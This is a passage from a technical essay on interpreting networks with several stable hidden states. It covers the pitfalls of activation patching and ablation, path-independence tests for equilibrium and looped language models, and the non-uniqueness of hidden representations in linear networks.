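For the same input (δ = 0°), this gives −0.5, the same score as two inputs 120° apart in a single state. For opposite inputs (δ = 180°), it gives +0.5, so across states an input scores as more similar to its opposite than to itself.

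The analysis works if every run is in the same state. The similarity matrix then has entries cos δ in either state, so two researchers who each kept all their runs in one state would get identical matrices, even if one used plus and the other minus. Independent restarts would mix the states, which multiplies about half of the entries between different runs by −½. One remedy in this network is to change the input gradually between values instead of restarting, because the hidden phases then turn with the input and stay in their state. Another is to compare the sums of the hidden arrows, which are the same in both states.

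### Patching

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes patching as replacing activations with values from a run on a different input. Multistability also allows patching between two runs that have the same input but different hidden states.

Suppose a researcher takes a run in the plus state and replaces h₁ with its value from the minus state, x − 60°. If h₂ is held at its original value, which is also x − 60°, both hidden arrows point in the same direction and the output shifts by 60° to x − 60°, even though the two original runs had the same output. If h₂ is free to relax while h₁ keeps its new value, the repulsion and the pull of the input move h₂ to x + 60°. The network is then in the minus state, and the output returns to x.

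If we also release h₁, both hidden units start from x − 60°, so without noise they stay together and come to rest at the unstable point, again with the output at x. Replacing both hidden phases at once puts the network into the minus state, and the output doesn't move.

Patching with values from a different input can go wrong less obviously. Suppose the donor's input is 30° ahead and the researcher patches h₁ while holding h₂ fixed. The output moves forward by 15° if the donor is in the plus state, but back by 45° if it is in the minus state. A researcher who hadn't recorded the states might conclude from the second result that h₁ represents the input with the wrong sign.

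With h₂ held, the 60° shift comes from a combination of hidden values that the network never settles into by itself. That combination has an energy of −0.5, well above the −1.5 of the stable states. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how common such combinations are. If the natural hidden states fill a disc of radius r around the origin, patching together the first coordinate of (r, 0) and the second of (0, r) gives (r, r), which lies outside the disc at a distance of r√2 from the origin. They prove that, with enough patches of this kind, some will land outside the natural region unless it is a box with sides parallel to the coordinate axes.

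Such states don't always invalidate a conclusion. Grant and colleagues consider a departure from natural states harmless to many claims if later layers respond as they would have without it. But they also construct a small ReLU network in which a patch produces the expected output through the wrong mechanism. The patch adds the average difference between the hidden states of classes A and B to a class-B example. The network's decision changes to A as predicted, but in one of the two cases this happens only because the patch activates a hidden unit that is inactive for every natural example of either class. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far patched states depart from natural ones and testing the same patch in several contexts.

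Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, patched hidden states between runs of the same prompt in a 1.5-billion-parameter language model. Random sampling led some runs to a correct answer and others to a false one. At the first step after the runs diverged, putting a hidden state from a false run into a correct one made the answer false in 68.5% of trials, averaged over the layers. The reverse patch corrected the answer in only 16.0%. Akarlar interprets this as a difference between two basins of attraction, one easier to enter than to leave.

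This parallel is weaker than it first appears, because the runs no longer share an input by that step. They have produced different tokens, which the model reads as part of its input. The asymmetry is also hard to interpret because the control experiments tested only the correction of false answers, so there is no matching baseline for corruption. When Akarlar sampled new answers without any patch, only 10.4% were correct, so some of the "corrupted" runs might have gone wrong anyway.

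### Removing or fixing a unit

Removing h₁ and its connections leaves the energy −½cos(h₂ − x) − ½cos(o − h₂). Its minimum is at h₂ = o = x, so the output doesn't change, but h₂ moves by 60°. If the researcher holds h₂ fixed, the output shifts by 60° instead.

Researchers often replace a unit's value with its average instead of removing it. The average of h₁ over both states is x. The table compares the options, starting from the plus state.

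| Intervention on h₁ | Output shift with h₂ held | Output shift with h₂ free | Final h₂ if free |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (h₁ = x + 60°) | 0° | 0° | x − 60° |
| Fix at the average, x | 30° | 60° | x − 120° |
| Fix at the minus-state value, x − 60° | 60° | 0° | x + 60° |
| Remove | 60° | 0° | x |

Once the network settles again, removal no longer changes the output, but the average shifts it twice as far as before. From the minus state, fixing h₁ at x would shift the output by 60° in the other direction. An intervention meant to be neutral therefore produces two possible outputs, while the intact network had one.

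Feedforward language models can also compensate for a missing part, although they do not settle through repeated updates. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that after researchers disabled one attention layer (a layer that moves information between positions in the text), another attention layer increased its effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found similar compensation for individual attention heads, the parallel parts of such a layer, though the amount varied between heads. In both cases, the change in the output understates what the disabled part did in the intact model.

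Compensation can come from opposition that existed before any damage. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) studied how four language models judge statements true or false. One or two neurons in each model accounted for more than half of the verdict's strength. The researchers moved these neurons in steps from their normal value to their value for a matching statement of opposite truth, and measured the contributions of 81 later components. The contributions of 68 changed roughly linearly, and 52 of those components already opposed the main neurons in the intact model. Weakening the main neurons reduced this opposition. The oscillator network compensates for a similar reason. Repulsion from h₁ holds h₂ away from x until h₁ is removed.

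When the network can settle again, however, the output no longer shifts linearly. In Ahmad and colleagues' terms, the angles x + 60°, x and x − 60° are the normal value, the midpoint and the full swap. With h₂ held, they shift the output linearly, by 0°, 30° and 60°. With h₂ free, they shift it by 0°, 60° and 0°. The full swap alone would suggest that h₁ has no influence on the output, while the midpoint would suggest a large influence.

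### Settling again in looped language models

Looped language models allow a direct comparison of brief and sustained interventions. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, tested Ouro, which passes its hidden state through the same 48 layers four times. They replaced one concept in the hidden state with another and checked whether the answer changed to match. It did in 38% of trials when they made the replacement in loops 2, 3 and 4, but in only 21% when they made it in loop 2 alone. In the failed loop-2 trials, the new answer had typically risen to seventh among the model's candidates by the end of that loop. By the end of loop 4, it had fallen to 44th and the original answer was first again.

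The later loops can restore a small deletion better than a large one. Deleting one concept's direction from the hidden state in loop 2 left all 42 correct answers intact, but deleting ten directions there left only six.

Settling again doesn't always undo a patch. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) reports an experiment with questions that require a chain of ten facts. Changing the hidden state in a single loop, by replacing the part that represented the current link, led the model to the answer implied by the replacement in 79% to 99% of cases. Later loops presumably continued the chain from the new link.

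Recovery also depends on whether the model keeps receiving its input. The oscillator network recovers because its input acts on the hidden units continuously. In *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) added random noise to the state at the start of the loop in eight models. Three of the models receive the prompt again at every pass, and their rates of broken, fluent and refused answers stayed about the same even when the noise was 50 times as large as the state. The other five carry the prompt only in the state, and noise four times as large as the state made them produce broken or unrelated text.

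These experiments show that a patching result for a looped model is incomplete unless the researcher reports how long they maintained the patch and whether the rest of the state could change during that time. None of the experiments shows that a looped model has several stable states for one input.

### When the states are not simple swaps

The example has a convenient solution because the hidden units have identical connections, so swapping them turns one stable state into the other and leaves their mean direction unchanged. A small change to the weights breaks this symmetry. Let h₁ connect to the input and output with weight √3/2 (about 0.87), and h₂ with half that weight. The output still always settles at x, but one stable state now has h₁ = x + 30° and h₂ = x − 90°, and the other has h₁ = x − 30° and h₂ = x + 90°.

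The mean direction of the hidden units is now x − 30° in one state and x + 30° in the other, so it no longer gives the input. But a sum that weights each hidden arrow by its connection to the output still points exactly to x in both states.

Some such combination exists in every oscillator network of this kind. An output unit comes to rest when its phase lines up with the sum of its neighbours' arrows, weighted by their connections to it, plus an arrow for its bias. If the output is the same in every stable state, the direction of that sum must be the same too. A researcher who finds this combination has therefore only recovered the output. To explain how the network computes its answer, the researcher would want intermediate quantities that also agree across states, but a constant output doesn't guarantee that any exist.

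The two states in the modified example are still mirror images about the direction of x. The biases in a trained network generally break this symmetry too. The stable states may then differ in ways that no swap or reflection describes, and their basins may have very different sizes. We can still train a probe on runs from many starts to look for quantities that agree across the states reached, but those quantities could differ in a state that no run reached.

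In some networks, even the most natural summary varies with the starting state. Goto, Lopez Rios and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromodulation-inspired gated associative memory networks*, simulated Hopfield-type memory networks with gates that can stop individual units from changing. The standard measure of successful recall is the overlap between the final state and the stored pattern. In an ordinary memory network, this overlap is nearly the same for every starting state that leads to that memory. With gates that are either fully open or fully closed, each memory becomes a cluster of stable states, and the final overlap depends on how closely the starting state resembled the stored pattern.

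## Tests from different starting states in equilibrium models and looped language models

The direct evidence for scatter in a trained network comes from 30 simulated oscillators trained on a task with four inputs. Researchers have also restarted larger networks from different states and found evidence against scatter. Equilibrium models that solve their task well usually reach the same hidden state from every starting state. In models that reach different states, changing the starting state tends to make the answer worse too. Looped language models are harder to judge, because most studies follow each run from a single starting state and check only whether it settles.

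### Equilibrium models

An equilibrium model applies a function f to its hidden state z again and again, supplying the input x each time, until the state stops changing. It reads its output from the result, which satisfies

z = f(x, z)

Such a z is a fixed point of f. The function can be a single layer or a block of a transformer, the design behind most language models. The basic design has no energy function that must decrease at each step, so it does not guarantee that the state converges.

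The simplest way to look for a fixed point is to apply zₜ₊₁ = f(x, zₜ) repeatedly. Many models instead use a root-finding algorithm, which can also converge to an unstable fixed point that repeated application of f would move away from.

Training needs only the fixed point, not the path to it. With w for a weight and I for the identity matrix, differentiating z = f(x, z) gives

dz/dw = (I − ∂f/∂z)⁻¹ ∂f/∂w

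As in equilibrium propagation, this gradient applies only to the fixed point that the run has reached.

### Conditions that guarantee one solution

*Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation* (Anil, Pokle and colleagues, 2022) illustrates path independence with two rules for updating a single number z, which replace it with either (z + 1)/2 or z + 1. If two runs start at 10 and −6, one step of the first rule takes them to 5.5 and −2.5, halving the gap from 16 to 8. After ten steps the gap is about 0.016 and both runs are close to 1. Under the second rule, the gap stays at 16 at every step, and there is no fixed point because z = z + 1 has no solution.

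The rule (z + 1)/2 is a contraction, which means that it brings any two states closer together by at least a fixed factor κ below 1:

‖f(x, a) − f(x, b)‖ ≤ κ‖a − b‖

A contraction can't have more than one fixed point. Applying it multiplies the distance between any two states by at most κ, which is less than 1, but leaves fixed points where they are, so the distance between two fixed points must be zero. Applying the contraction repeatedly converges to the fixed point from any starting state, because the distance to it shrinks by at least the factor κ at each step.

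Contraction is sufficient but not necessary for a unique fixed point. For example, f(x, z) = x − 2z has exactly one fixed point, z = x/3, but each application of f doubles the distance from it. The monotone design that Winston and Kolter proposed in 2020 covers such cases. In one dimension, it makes z − f(x, z) increase with z at no less than some positive minimum rate, so that it crosses zero exactly once. Here z − f(x, z) is 3z − x, which increases at a rate of 3. A solver that moves z only a third of the way towards f(x, z) reaches x/3 in one step.

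A guarantee of a unique solution is of little use if the solution doesn't depend on the input. The rule (z + 1)/2, for example, always converges to 1. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) therefore lists dependence on the input as a separate requirement, alongside attraction towards the fixed point. Replacing the 1 with the input x gives (z + x)/2, which is still a contraction but converges to x. Supplying the input at every step is called input injection. Without it, a path-independent network would reach the same final state for every input, so any network that solves its task without injection must be path dependent.

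Most equilibrium models are not designed to satisfy either condition. Anil and colleagues studied unrestricted models because it is unclear whether forcing a contraction limits what a network can learn. An unrestricted model can have several solutions even with input injection. For example, a single hidden unit with f(x, z) = tanh(2z + x) has stable fixed points near 0.97 and −0.93 when x = 0.2, and the starting state determines which one a run reaches. The negative one disappears at about x = 0.53, and when x = 1, the only fixed point is near 1. Restarts at one input therefore can't show whether the solution is unique at another.

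### The Asymptotic Alignment score

To find out which kind of solution a trained network has learned, Anil and colleagues restart it from states that belong to other inputs. Their Asymptotic Alignment score works as follows for two inputs, x₁ and x₂:

1. Start both runs from the state used in training, often the zero vector, and let them settle at z₁ and z₂.
2. Swap the results. Run the network on x₁ starting from z₂, and on x₂ starting from z₁, and call the new results z₁′ and z₂′.
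3. Calculate the cosine similarity of z₁ and z₁′, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. Do the same for z₂ and z₂′, and average the two values.

In practice, the batches of inputs are larger. A score of 1 means the restarted runs ended in the same direction as the original ones.

Because the score compares hidden states, it can detect differences between restarts that don't appear in the output. The hand-solved oscillator network always gives the correct output, but its two stable states have a similarity of −0.5. If restarts reached both states equally often, the average similarity would be 0.25.

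The swapped states might all lie in one small region, in which case the test would miss basins elsewhere. Anil and colleagues therefore ran a stress test in which an optimization algorithm searched for starting states that would lead to a different fixed point. The algorithm could choose any starting state, and they repeated the search several times. The two tasks were finding the path through a maze and prefix sum, which requires reporting after each bit of a string whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. The networks had trained on 9-by-9 mazes and 32-bit strings, and the stress test used 13-by-13 mazes and 64-bit strings.

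| Network and task | Score | Accuracy | Score under attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path dependent, mazes | 0.32 | 87% | 0.09 | 0% |
| Path independent, mazes | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 | 100% |
| Path dependent, prefix sum | 0.62 | 67% | 0.18 | 0% |
| Path independent, prefix sum | 0.99 | 100% | 0.99 | 100% |

The search found no second solution in either path-independent network. This is much stronger evidence for a single solution than 100 random restarts, because the search is designed to find exceptions, though it could still miss one.

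In the path-dependent networks, both the hidden state and the answer went wrong, whereas the oscillators' output stayed correct even though a hidden unit's value varied. Differences in training probably explain part of this. The oscillators were trained from random starts, so training could correct wrong outputs in other stable states. An equilibrium model that always trains from the zero vector gets no correction at fixed points it doesn't reach during training. The 0% result is also a worst case, since the attack searched for the most misleading start. Ordinary restarts would probably cause fewer errors.

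Beyond these four networks, Anil and colleagues found a strong correlation between score and accuracy when they varied the depth, learning rate, solver and gradient method, provided that the networks ran for enough steps. A network like the 30-unit oscillator network, with a low score and perfect accuracy, would be an exception. The strength of the correlation suggests that such exceptions are uncommon among equilibrium models on these tasks.

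### Raising and lowering path independence

To test whether the correlation was causal, Anil and colleagues retrained 12 of the prefix-sum networks in ways meant to change their path independence. In one version, half of the examples in each batch started from zero and half from random noise. In another, the number of steps varied at random during training. Both changes raised the alignment scores and improved accuracy, including on strings longer than those in training. A third version, which added a penalty for reaching similar fixed points from different random starts, lowered both the scores and accuracy.

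Training from random starts thus made the hidden states agree, although the loss only required the outputs to agree. In the oscillator network, the same kind of training corrected the output but left a hidden unit's values scattered. The two kinds of network differ in too many ways to tell what caused the different results, but the oscillator result shows that training from random starts doesn't guarantee a single hidden state.

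A network can be path independent even if its state never settles. In one maze network, two different solvers ended in two different limit cycles (repeating sequences of states). The network still had alignment scores of 0.99 and solved more than 99.9% of mazes with either solver. Anyone interpreting such a network has to report the solver and the step at which they read the state, because both can change the hidden values.

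A network may also be far from convergence during training but converge when run for more steps. Some networks trained with only five steps, from a mixture of zero and random starting states, performed poorly at five steps. When Anil and colleagues ran them for many more steps, they converged and solved the task perfectly.

The scores are also useful for single examples. In the prefix-sum networks trained with mixed starts, agreement between restarts tended to be high for correct predictions and low for wrong ones. Low agreement can therefore flag a doubtful answer even when the correct answer is unknown.

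### Language models that start from noise

Several looped language models are close relatives of equilibrium models. The best known is Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion parameters that Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained on 800 billion tokens. Two initial layers turn the text into a representation e. A block of four layers then updates a hidden state s, which starts as random noise:

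s₀ = random noise, sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁)

After the last loop, two final layers turn the state into probabilities for the next token. During training, the number of loops varied at random around an average of 32. Geiping and colleagues chose the random start and the repeated input because earlier work, including that of Anil and colleagues, had linked both to path independence.

Ouro, the looped model in Wang and Reid's patching experiments, carries the prompt only in its state. Olszowiec and colleagues call this a carry loop, and they call Huginn's design a re-read loop. Researchers can change the starting state of a re-read loop while keeping the input fixed. They can't do this with a carry loop because its starting state is the input. A carry loop that reached the same final state from every start would therefore give the same answer to every prompt.

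Geiping and colleagues restarted Huginn from several random states and report that it is path independent. A given token's state showed the same kind of movement from every start. For many tokens, the state settled at a fixed point. For others, such as the "3" in a question about a three-egg omelette, it kept circling in an orbit. For a few, which they call sliders, it kept drifting in one direction, as it did for "wrong" in another prompt.

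The evidence is plotted trajectories for selected tokens, so it doesn't show how often runs from different starting states agree across ordinary text. Two runs can also follow the same orbit but be at different points on it after 32 loops. Both would count as path independent, but a probe reading the state at loop 32 would get different values.

Huginn also works with starting states that were not used in training. When Geiping and colleagues started each token from the previous token's final state, the model converged in one or two fewer loops on average.

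It is unclear whether language models gain much from random starts. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part I* (2026) compared two large models that were matched except that one started from a random state and the other started directly from the input. Random starts raised scores by more than one point on two of ten benchmarks and lowered them by more than one point on four. The paper notes that it did not measure whether different starts lead to the same result.

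*Equilibrium Reasoners* (2026) uses random starts at test time as well. It trains models from a new random state on each run, so training penalizes wrong predictions from any start. At test time, it restarts the models on the same problem to explore different basins of attraction. Having several basins is useful here as long as some lead to the correct answer.

Other designs avoid randomness. In *Solve the Loop* (Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026), an ordinary transformer proposes an answer, and a second network refines it until it reaches a fixed point. The input therefore determines both the starting state and the result. As with oscillators that always start at the same angle, this makes a run repeatable but doesn't show that the fixed point is unique. The proposal is also an input to every refinement step, so a restart test would have to change the starting state while keeping the injected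 proposal the same.

### Which looped models settle

Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, ran four models for 128 loops on mathematical word problems and measured how far each earlier state was from the final state. Huginn, Parcae and a version of Llama with an added loop quickly approached a fixed point, but Ouro kept drifting.

At a fixed point of the whole loop, different layers can still produce different states. Huginn's loop has four layers, and the state after each one approaches its own fixed point, so the state settles into a short cycle that repeats in every loop. If a full loop returns a state to itself, the first layer receives the same input in every loop and so produces the same output each time, and the same is then true of each later layer.

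Orbits and sliders were rare. Without a system prompt (introductory instructions before the question), about 0.02% of Huginn's tokens failed to reach a fixed point. With the long prompt that Geiping and colleagues used for their orbit plots, the share rose to 0.14%, and 2.81% of questions contained at least one such token. In the looped Llama, the share rounded to zero under every prompt. Blayney and colleagues chose the thresholds for these categories by looking at trajectories, and they warn that the exact percentages depend on that choice.

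Olszowiec and colleagues tested eight models with a looser criterion, counting a token as settled if the state's last steps were less than a quarter as long as its first ones. In the three re-read models (Huginn, Parcae and a looped version of OLMo), 98% to 100% of tokens settled. The share was equally high in LoopUS, a carry model whose loop includes a smoothing step. In the larger Ouro model, 93% to 96% of tokens settled. In the smaller one, only 10% to 19% did, or 40% to 62% after additional training for reasoning. Harder mathematical problems barely changed these shares.

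Input injection helps to explain the difference. Blayney and colleagues write one loop as a linear part plus a nonlinear remainder. In a simplified form, the linear part is

sₜ₊₁ = ρsₜ + Be

where B is a matrix that feeds in the input representation e. If two runs start from different states, the linear part multiplies the gap between them by ρ in each loop. With ρ = 0.25, less than a thousandth of the gap remains after five loops. With ρ = 1, the gap never shrinks. When Blayney and colleagues trained small models with fixed values of ρ, the model with 0.25 stayed stable far beyond the number of loops it had trained on. In the model with 1.0, the state kept growing and the predictions deteriorated.

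The training schedule also affects how well a looped model predicts when it runs for more loops than it did in training. In *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained models with exactly five loops. When the gradient went back through all five, running the trained model for 64 loops raised its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by more than 25%. When the gradient went back through only the last two, perplexity rose by at most 2%.

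A model's internal state can be stable and still give a wrong answer. In *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained small looped transformers to add four-digit numbers. Some designs kept the state within bounds but led it to fixed points with wrong answers. To address this, they added a penalty that makes the loop contract near the states it visits, and they varied the number of loops randomly during training. With both changes, a version of Ouro lost 8.26% from its peak accuracy on mathematical word problems after eight loops, compared with 20.47% without them.

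### Settling from one start and agreement between many

None of these measurements shows that a model has only one stable state for a given input. The unit tanh(2z + x) passes all of them. When x = 0.2, every ordinary run settles within a few loops, its steps shrink quickly, and the loop contracts strongly near both stable states. Yet roughly half of the possible starting values lead to 0.97 and the rest lead to −0.93.

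Huang and colleagues prove that every starting state in a region leads to the same fixed point if the states of the earlier tokens converge and the current token's update is a contraction throughout that region and keeps the state inside it. The contraction condition must hold for every pair of states in the region, so shrinking steps along one run don't establish it.

The noise experiments of Olszowiec and colleagues come closer to a restart test because they changed the starting state but not the injected prompt. The re-read models wrote about as many fluent answers as before, but the answers changed. Their word overlap with the noise-free answer was between 0.53 and 0.78 when the noise was four times as large as the state, and between 0.39 and 0.77 at the highest noise level. These models always chose the most likely token, so a perfectly path-independent model would have repeated its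 answer word for word.

The changed wording doesn't prove that there are several stable states either. The re-read models ran for only 8 or 16 loops, and a small remaining difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens is chosen. Every later token then follows different text. Comparing the hidden states for the first generated token would avoid this problem, because the preceding text is still identical.

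Average prediction error is an even weaker test, because different hidden states can lead to equally good predictions. *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* (Logan, 2026) evaluated a small model similar to Huginn with starting states of noise and zero. The losses were 3.20 and 3.19, respectively, although the two evaluations used different amounts of text.

More direct tests from 2026 use small transformers trained on algorithmic tasks. In *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained looped transformers to combine a sequence of permutations step by step and report the running result at each position. Partway through a run on sequence B, they replaced the states at the positions already solved with those from a run on sequence A. One network kept A's results at 97% to 100% of these positions. Another, trained on a different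 set of permutations, returned to B's results at 99% of them.

In the network that kept A's results, the final state depends on the path taken to reach it, and the answer changes with that state. The network that returned to B's results behaves like a path-independent one, at least for this disturbance. This kind of repair was rare. In a related test, Zhang and colleagues disturbed single stored results in four kinds of network, and only one kind repaired them.

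For large language models, a natural next step would be to calculate alignment scores for each of many tokens, using many random starting states and enough loops to tell whether the resulting states are converging slowly or staying scattered. Huginn would be a good candidate because it already draws a new starting state for every token.

### The same end state after different computations

Even if restarts agree and the hidden state is unique, a researcher can't recover from that state how the network arrived at it. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this with 64 looped transformers trained on two tasks, tracking whether a string has an odd or even number of ones and adding one to a binary number. All 64 were perfect on inputs of the lengths they had trained on, but their accuracy on longer inputs ranged from 0% to 100%. Even among networks that differed only in their random seed, it ranged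 from 10% to 95%.

Zhang and colleagues then tried to rank the networks using common measures of what a loop does. They skipped a loop to see whether the answer changed, and they compared hidden states, attention patterns and local slopes between successive loops. Skipping one loop never changed a correct answer in any of the 50 networks with enough solved examples to test. The other measures had little relation to performance on longer inputs, with rank correlations between −0.32 and 0.32.

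This follows from the definition of a fixed point. Let G be one loop of the network for a given input, and h a state with G(h) = h. Applying G one more or one fewer time still gives h, so slopes, attention patterns and features calculated at h are the same in every later loop. One network may find the answer by a shortcut in its first loop, and another may work through the sequence step by step for ten loops, but these measurements look alike once both have finished.

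Zhang and colleagues measured when each answer becomes final. For an input of length n, let τ(n, i) be the first loop after which the decoded answer at position i no longer changes. If the largest τ(n, i) across positions stays constant as n grows, the network uses a shortcut. If it grows with the logarithm of n, the network combines parts of the sequence in parallel, and if it grows in proportion to n, the network works through the sequence in order.

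On the permutation tasks, the networks that learned the task solved the positions in order, a constant number per loop. The training schedule determined this number. Networks trained with as many loops as positions solved one position per loop, and those trained with half as many loops solved two. Activation patching confirmed that the moving boundary between solved and unsolved positions has a causal role. Changing the state at one position in one loop damaged only later positions, and generally only those the boundary had not yet passed.

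Measures of this early phase also predicted which networks would handle longer inputs. The table gives their rank correlations with accuracy on longer inputs for three groups of 16 networks. Networks within a group differ only in random seed. S₄ is the set of all 24 permutations of four objects, and A₅ is a set of 60 permutations of five objects. "Completion" is the share of the work a network finishes within its normal number of loops at the longest training length.

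| Measure | S₄ | A₅ | Odd or even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| Similarity of successive hidden states | −0.02 | −0.77 | 0.01 |
| Asymptotic Alignment score | 0.31 | −0.66 | 0.21 |

The alignment score predicted accuracy poorly here, although it had tracked accuracy closely for Anil and colleagues. On A₅, more path-independent networks even tended to generalize worse, probably because many of the networks failed to get past the second position. A network that stops computing early can easily reach the same state from every start. Anil and colleagues also compared networks with different designs and training settings, whereas the networks within each group here share the same design and settings. A high score is therefore evidence that the hidden state is unique, but not that the network has learned the intended procedure.

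These networks have at most 25 million parameters and perform tasks with known intermediate results. Nobody yet knows whether large looped models also work through a problem at a steady pace. But the argument about fixed points applies to any model whose state has converged.

### Lenses and probes at the last loop

A lens converts a hidden state into token predictions, in the simplest case by applying the model's own output layer. At the last loop of a converged model, a lens shows the answer but not when the model reached it. Olszowiec and colleagues found that this timing differs greatly between models. In six of their eight models, the top candidate after the first loop was already the final one for 76% to 89% of generated tokens. In Huginn the figure was 33%, and it took 8 to 11 loops to reach 90%.

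A researcher who reads only the end state can also miss information that an earlier loop contained. For 3% to 11% of the tokens in the prompts, some loop predicted the correct next token but the last one did not, so the researcher might conclude that the model never predicted it.

Probes have the same limitation. Blayney and colleagues trained linear probes on every layer of every loop to pick the right answer to multiple-choice science questions. In Huginn, accuracy rose sharply over about the first ten loops and then levelled off. A probe trained only at the end would reach the higher accuracy but would not show the earlier rise. Accuracy can also depend on the layer within a loop. In Ouro, the early layers of later loops turn the state back into a form that the output layer can't read well, so a lens's accuracy falls and then recovers within each loop.

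Agreement between late loops adds little support to an interpretation. If a sparse autoencoder finds the same features in loops 30, 31 and 32 of a converged model, the three results come from nearly the same state. Patching in those loops is also weak evidence, because the computation of interest may already be over. To find out how the model reached its answer, a researcher has to record and patch states before they converge, which happens at different loops for different tokens. In Logan's model, half of the tokens had converged by about the sixth loop, while one in ten was still changing at the eighth.

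Restarts are still necessary for a probe that reads every loop, because a probe trained in one stable state can fail in another, as happened in the hand-solved oscillator network. In models that start from noise, early loops need particular care because their states still carry traces of the different random starts. Some scatter between runs is therefore expected before they converge, even if the end state is unique.

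Huginn's converged states can replace the whole path for predicting the next token, but not for explaining how the model got there. When a language model generates text, its attention layers read stored records of earlier tokens, and a looped model normally stores one set of records per loop. Huang and colleagues report that Huginn solves mathematical word problems about equally well if it keeps only the records from the last loop, while Ouro's accuracy collapses.

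## Proofs about linear networks: when the task determines the hidden layer

Restart tests cannot show how much hidden states differ between networks that compute the same function with different weights. Braun and colleagues worked out how large these differences can be in the simplest networks with a hidden layer. The task alone determines almost nothing about the hidden layer. If the weights or the hidden responses must also be as small as possible, only one pattern of similarities between hidden responses is possible.

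### An example with two inputs

The networks have two layers of weights and no activation function. The first layer, W₁, turns an input x into the hidden response h = W₁x, and the readout, W₂, turns h into the output y = W₂h. Such a network can compute only linear functions, and its output for a given input depends only on the product W₂W₁.

Suppose the input (1, 0) has the target 1 and the input (0, 1) has the target 0. A network with two hidden units can solve this task with the hidden responses (1, a) and (0, c) and the readout (1, 0). The readout uses only the first hidden unit, so the outputs are 1 and 0 whatever a and c are. The cosine similarity of the two hidden responses does depend on a and c:

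similarity = ac / (|c| √(1 + a²))

The table compares three choices. The last column gives the sum of the squares of all hidden responses and readout weights. This sum determines the damage done by noise in the weights.

| a | c | Hidden responses | Cosine similarity | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | (1, 3) and (0, 3) | 0.95 | 20 |
| 3 | −3 | (1, 3) and (0, −3) | −0.95 | 20 |
| 0 | 0 | (1, 0) and (0, 0) | undefined | 2 |

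Representational similarity analysis would make the two inputs look nearly the same in the first network and nearly opposite in the second. Yet both networks compute the same function, y = x₁, for every possible input.

The same hidden layer can also serve different functions. If we keep the hidden responses (1, 3) and (0, 3) but change the readout to (−1, ⅓), the outputs become 0 and 1 instead of 1 and 0, while the similarity matrix of the hidden responses stays the same.

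### Four classes of optimal solutions

In general, an input has up to three parts. The relevant part affects the correct output. The irrelevant part varies in the training data without affecting the correct output, and the unobserved part never occurs in the training data. In the example, x₁ is relevant and x₂ is irrelevant. If the training data had contained only the input (1, 0), x₂ would be unobserved.

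Braun and colleagues assume that the hidden layer is at least as wide as the narrower of the input and output layers. An earlier theorem then guarantees that every local minimum of the squared error is global. They distinguish four classes among these optimal solutions. Here ‖M‖² is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix M, and X is the matrix whose columns are the training inputs.

- General linear solutions are all weights that reach the lowest possible training error. If x₂ is unobserved, y = x₁ + 5x₂ is as good as y = x₁.
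- Least-squares solutions also minimize ‖W₂W₁‖², so their output ignores the unobserved part of the input.
- Minimum representation-norm solutions minimize ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖², the size of the hidden responses plus the size of the readout.
- Minimum weight-norm solutions minimize ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖², the total size of the weights.

The general and least-squares classes allow the same hidden responses to the training inputs:

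H = Q√S VᵀX + ΓPX

Vᵀ picks out the relevant directions of the input, and the diagonal matrix S contains how strongly each one affects the correct output. P keeps only the irrelevant part of the input. Q can be any matrix with linearly independent columns. It may rotate, stretch or skew the relevant part, because the readout can undo these changes. Γ adds responses to the irrelevant part, and can be any matrix for which the readout can cancel those responses.

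The example illustrates the condition on Γ. If the hidden responses are instead (1, 0) and (2, c), the irrelevant input also activates the first hidden unit, but the readout (1, −2/c) still gives the outputs 1 and 0 for any nonzero c. If c were zero, both responses would lie on the same line through the origin, and no readout could map (1, 0) to 1 and (2, 0) to 0.

Braun and colleagues demonstrate this freedom on a task with 16 items, where the targets describe each item's place in a hierarchy of living things and objects. They find optimal weights for which the hidden responses to the items form a picture of an elephant. This network's similarity matrix is highly structured, but the structure is unrelated to the hierarchy.

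Minimizing the weight norm removes this freedom. The solutions are

W₁ = R√S Vᵀ and W₂ = U√S Rᵀ

where U contains the output directions that belong to the input directions in V. The term with Γ has gone, because responses to irrelevant inputs make the weights larger without reducing the error. Each strength s is split evenly between the layers as √s times √s, just as minimizing a² + b² under the condition ab = 6 gave a = b = √6. The matrix R is still free, but its columns have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, so it can only rotate or reflect the hidden responses. When we calculate the similarity matrix, R cancels, because RᵀR is the identity matrix:

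HᵀH = XᵀV√S RᵀR √S VᵀX = XᵀVSVᵀX

The right-hand side depends only on the training data, so every minimum weight-norm solution has the same similarity matrix. Minimum representation-norm solutions also share a matrix, but usually a different one. In the hierarchy task, the hidden responses of minimum representation-norm solutions are more similar for items that are closer in the hierarchy. In minimum weight-norm solutions, the similarities depend on both the hierarchy and the input statistics. The two classes coincide when the input features are uncorrelated and equally strong, as in the two-input example, where solutions in both classes have a = c = 0 or a rotated version of it.

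### Similarity analysis, linear prediction and decoders

To see how these classes affect common methods, Braun and colleagues moved the weights of small linear networks at random among the optimal solutions. The networks had six inputs, 16 hidden units and two outputs, and had to fit four examples.

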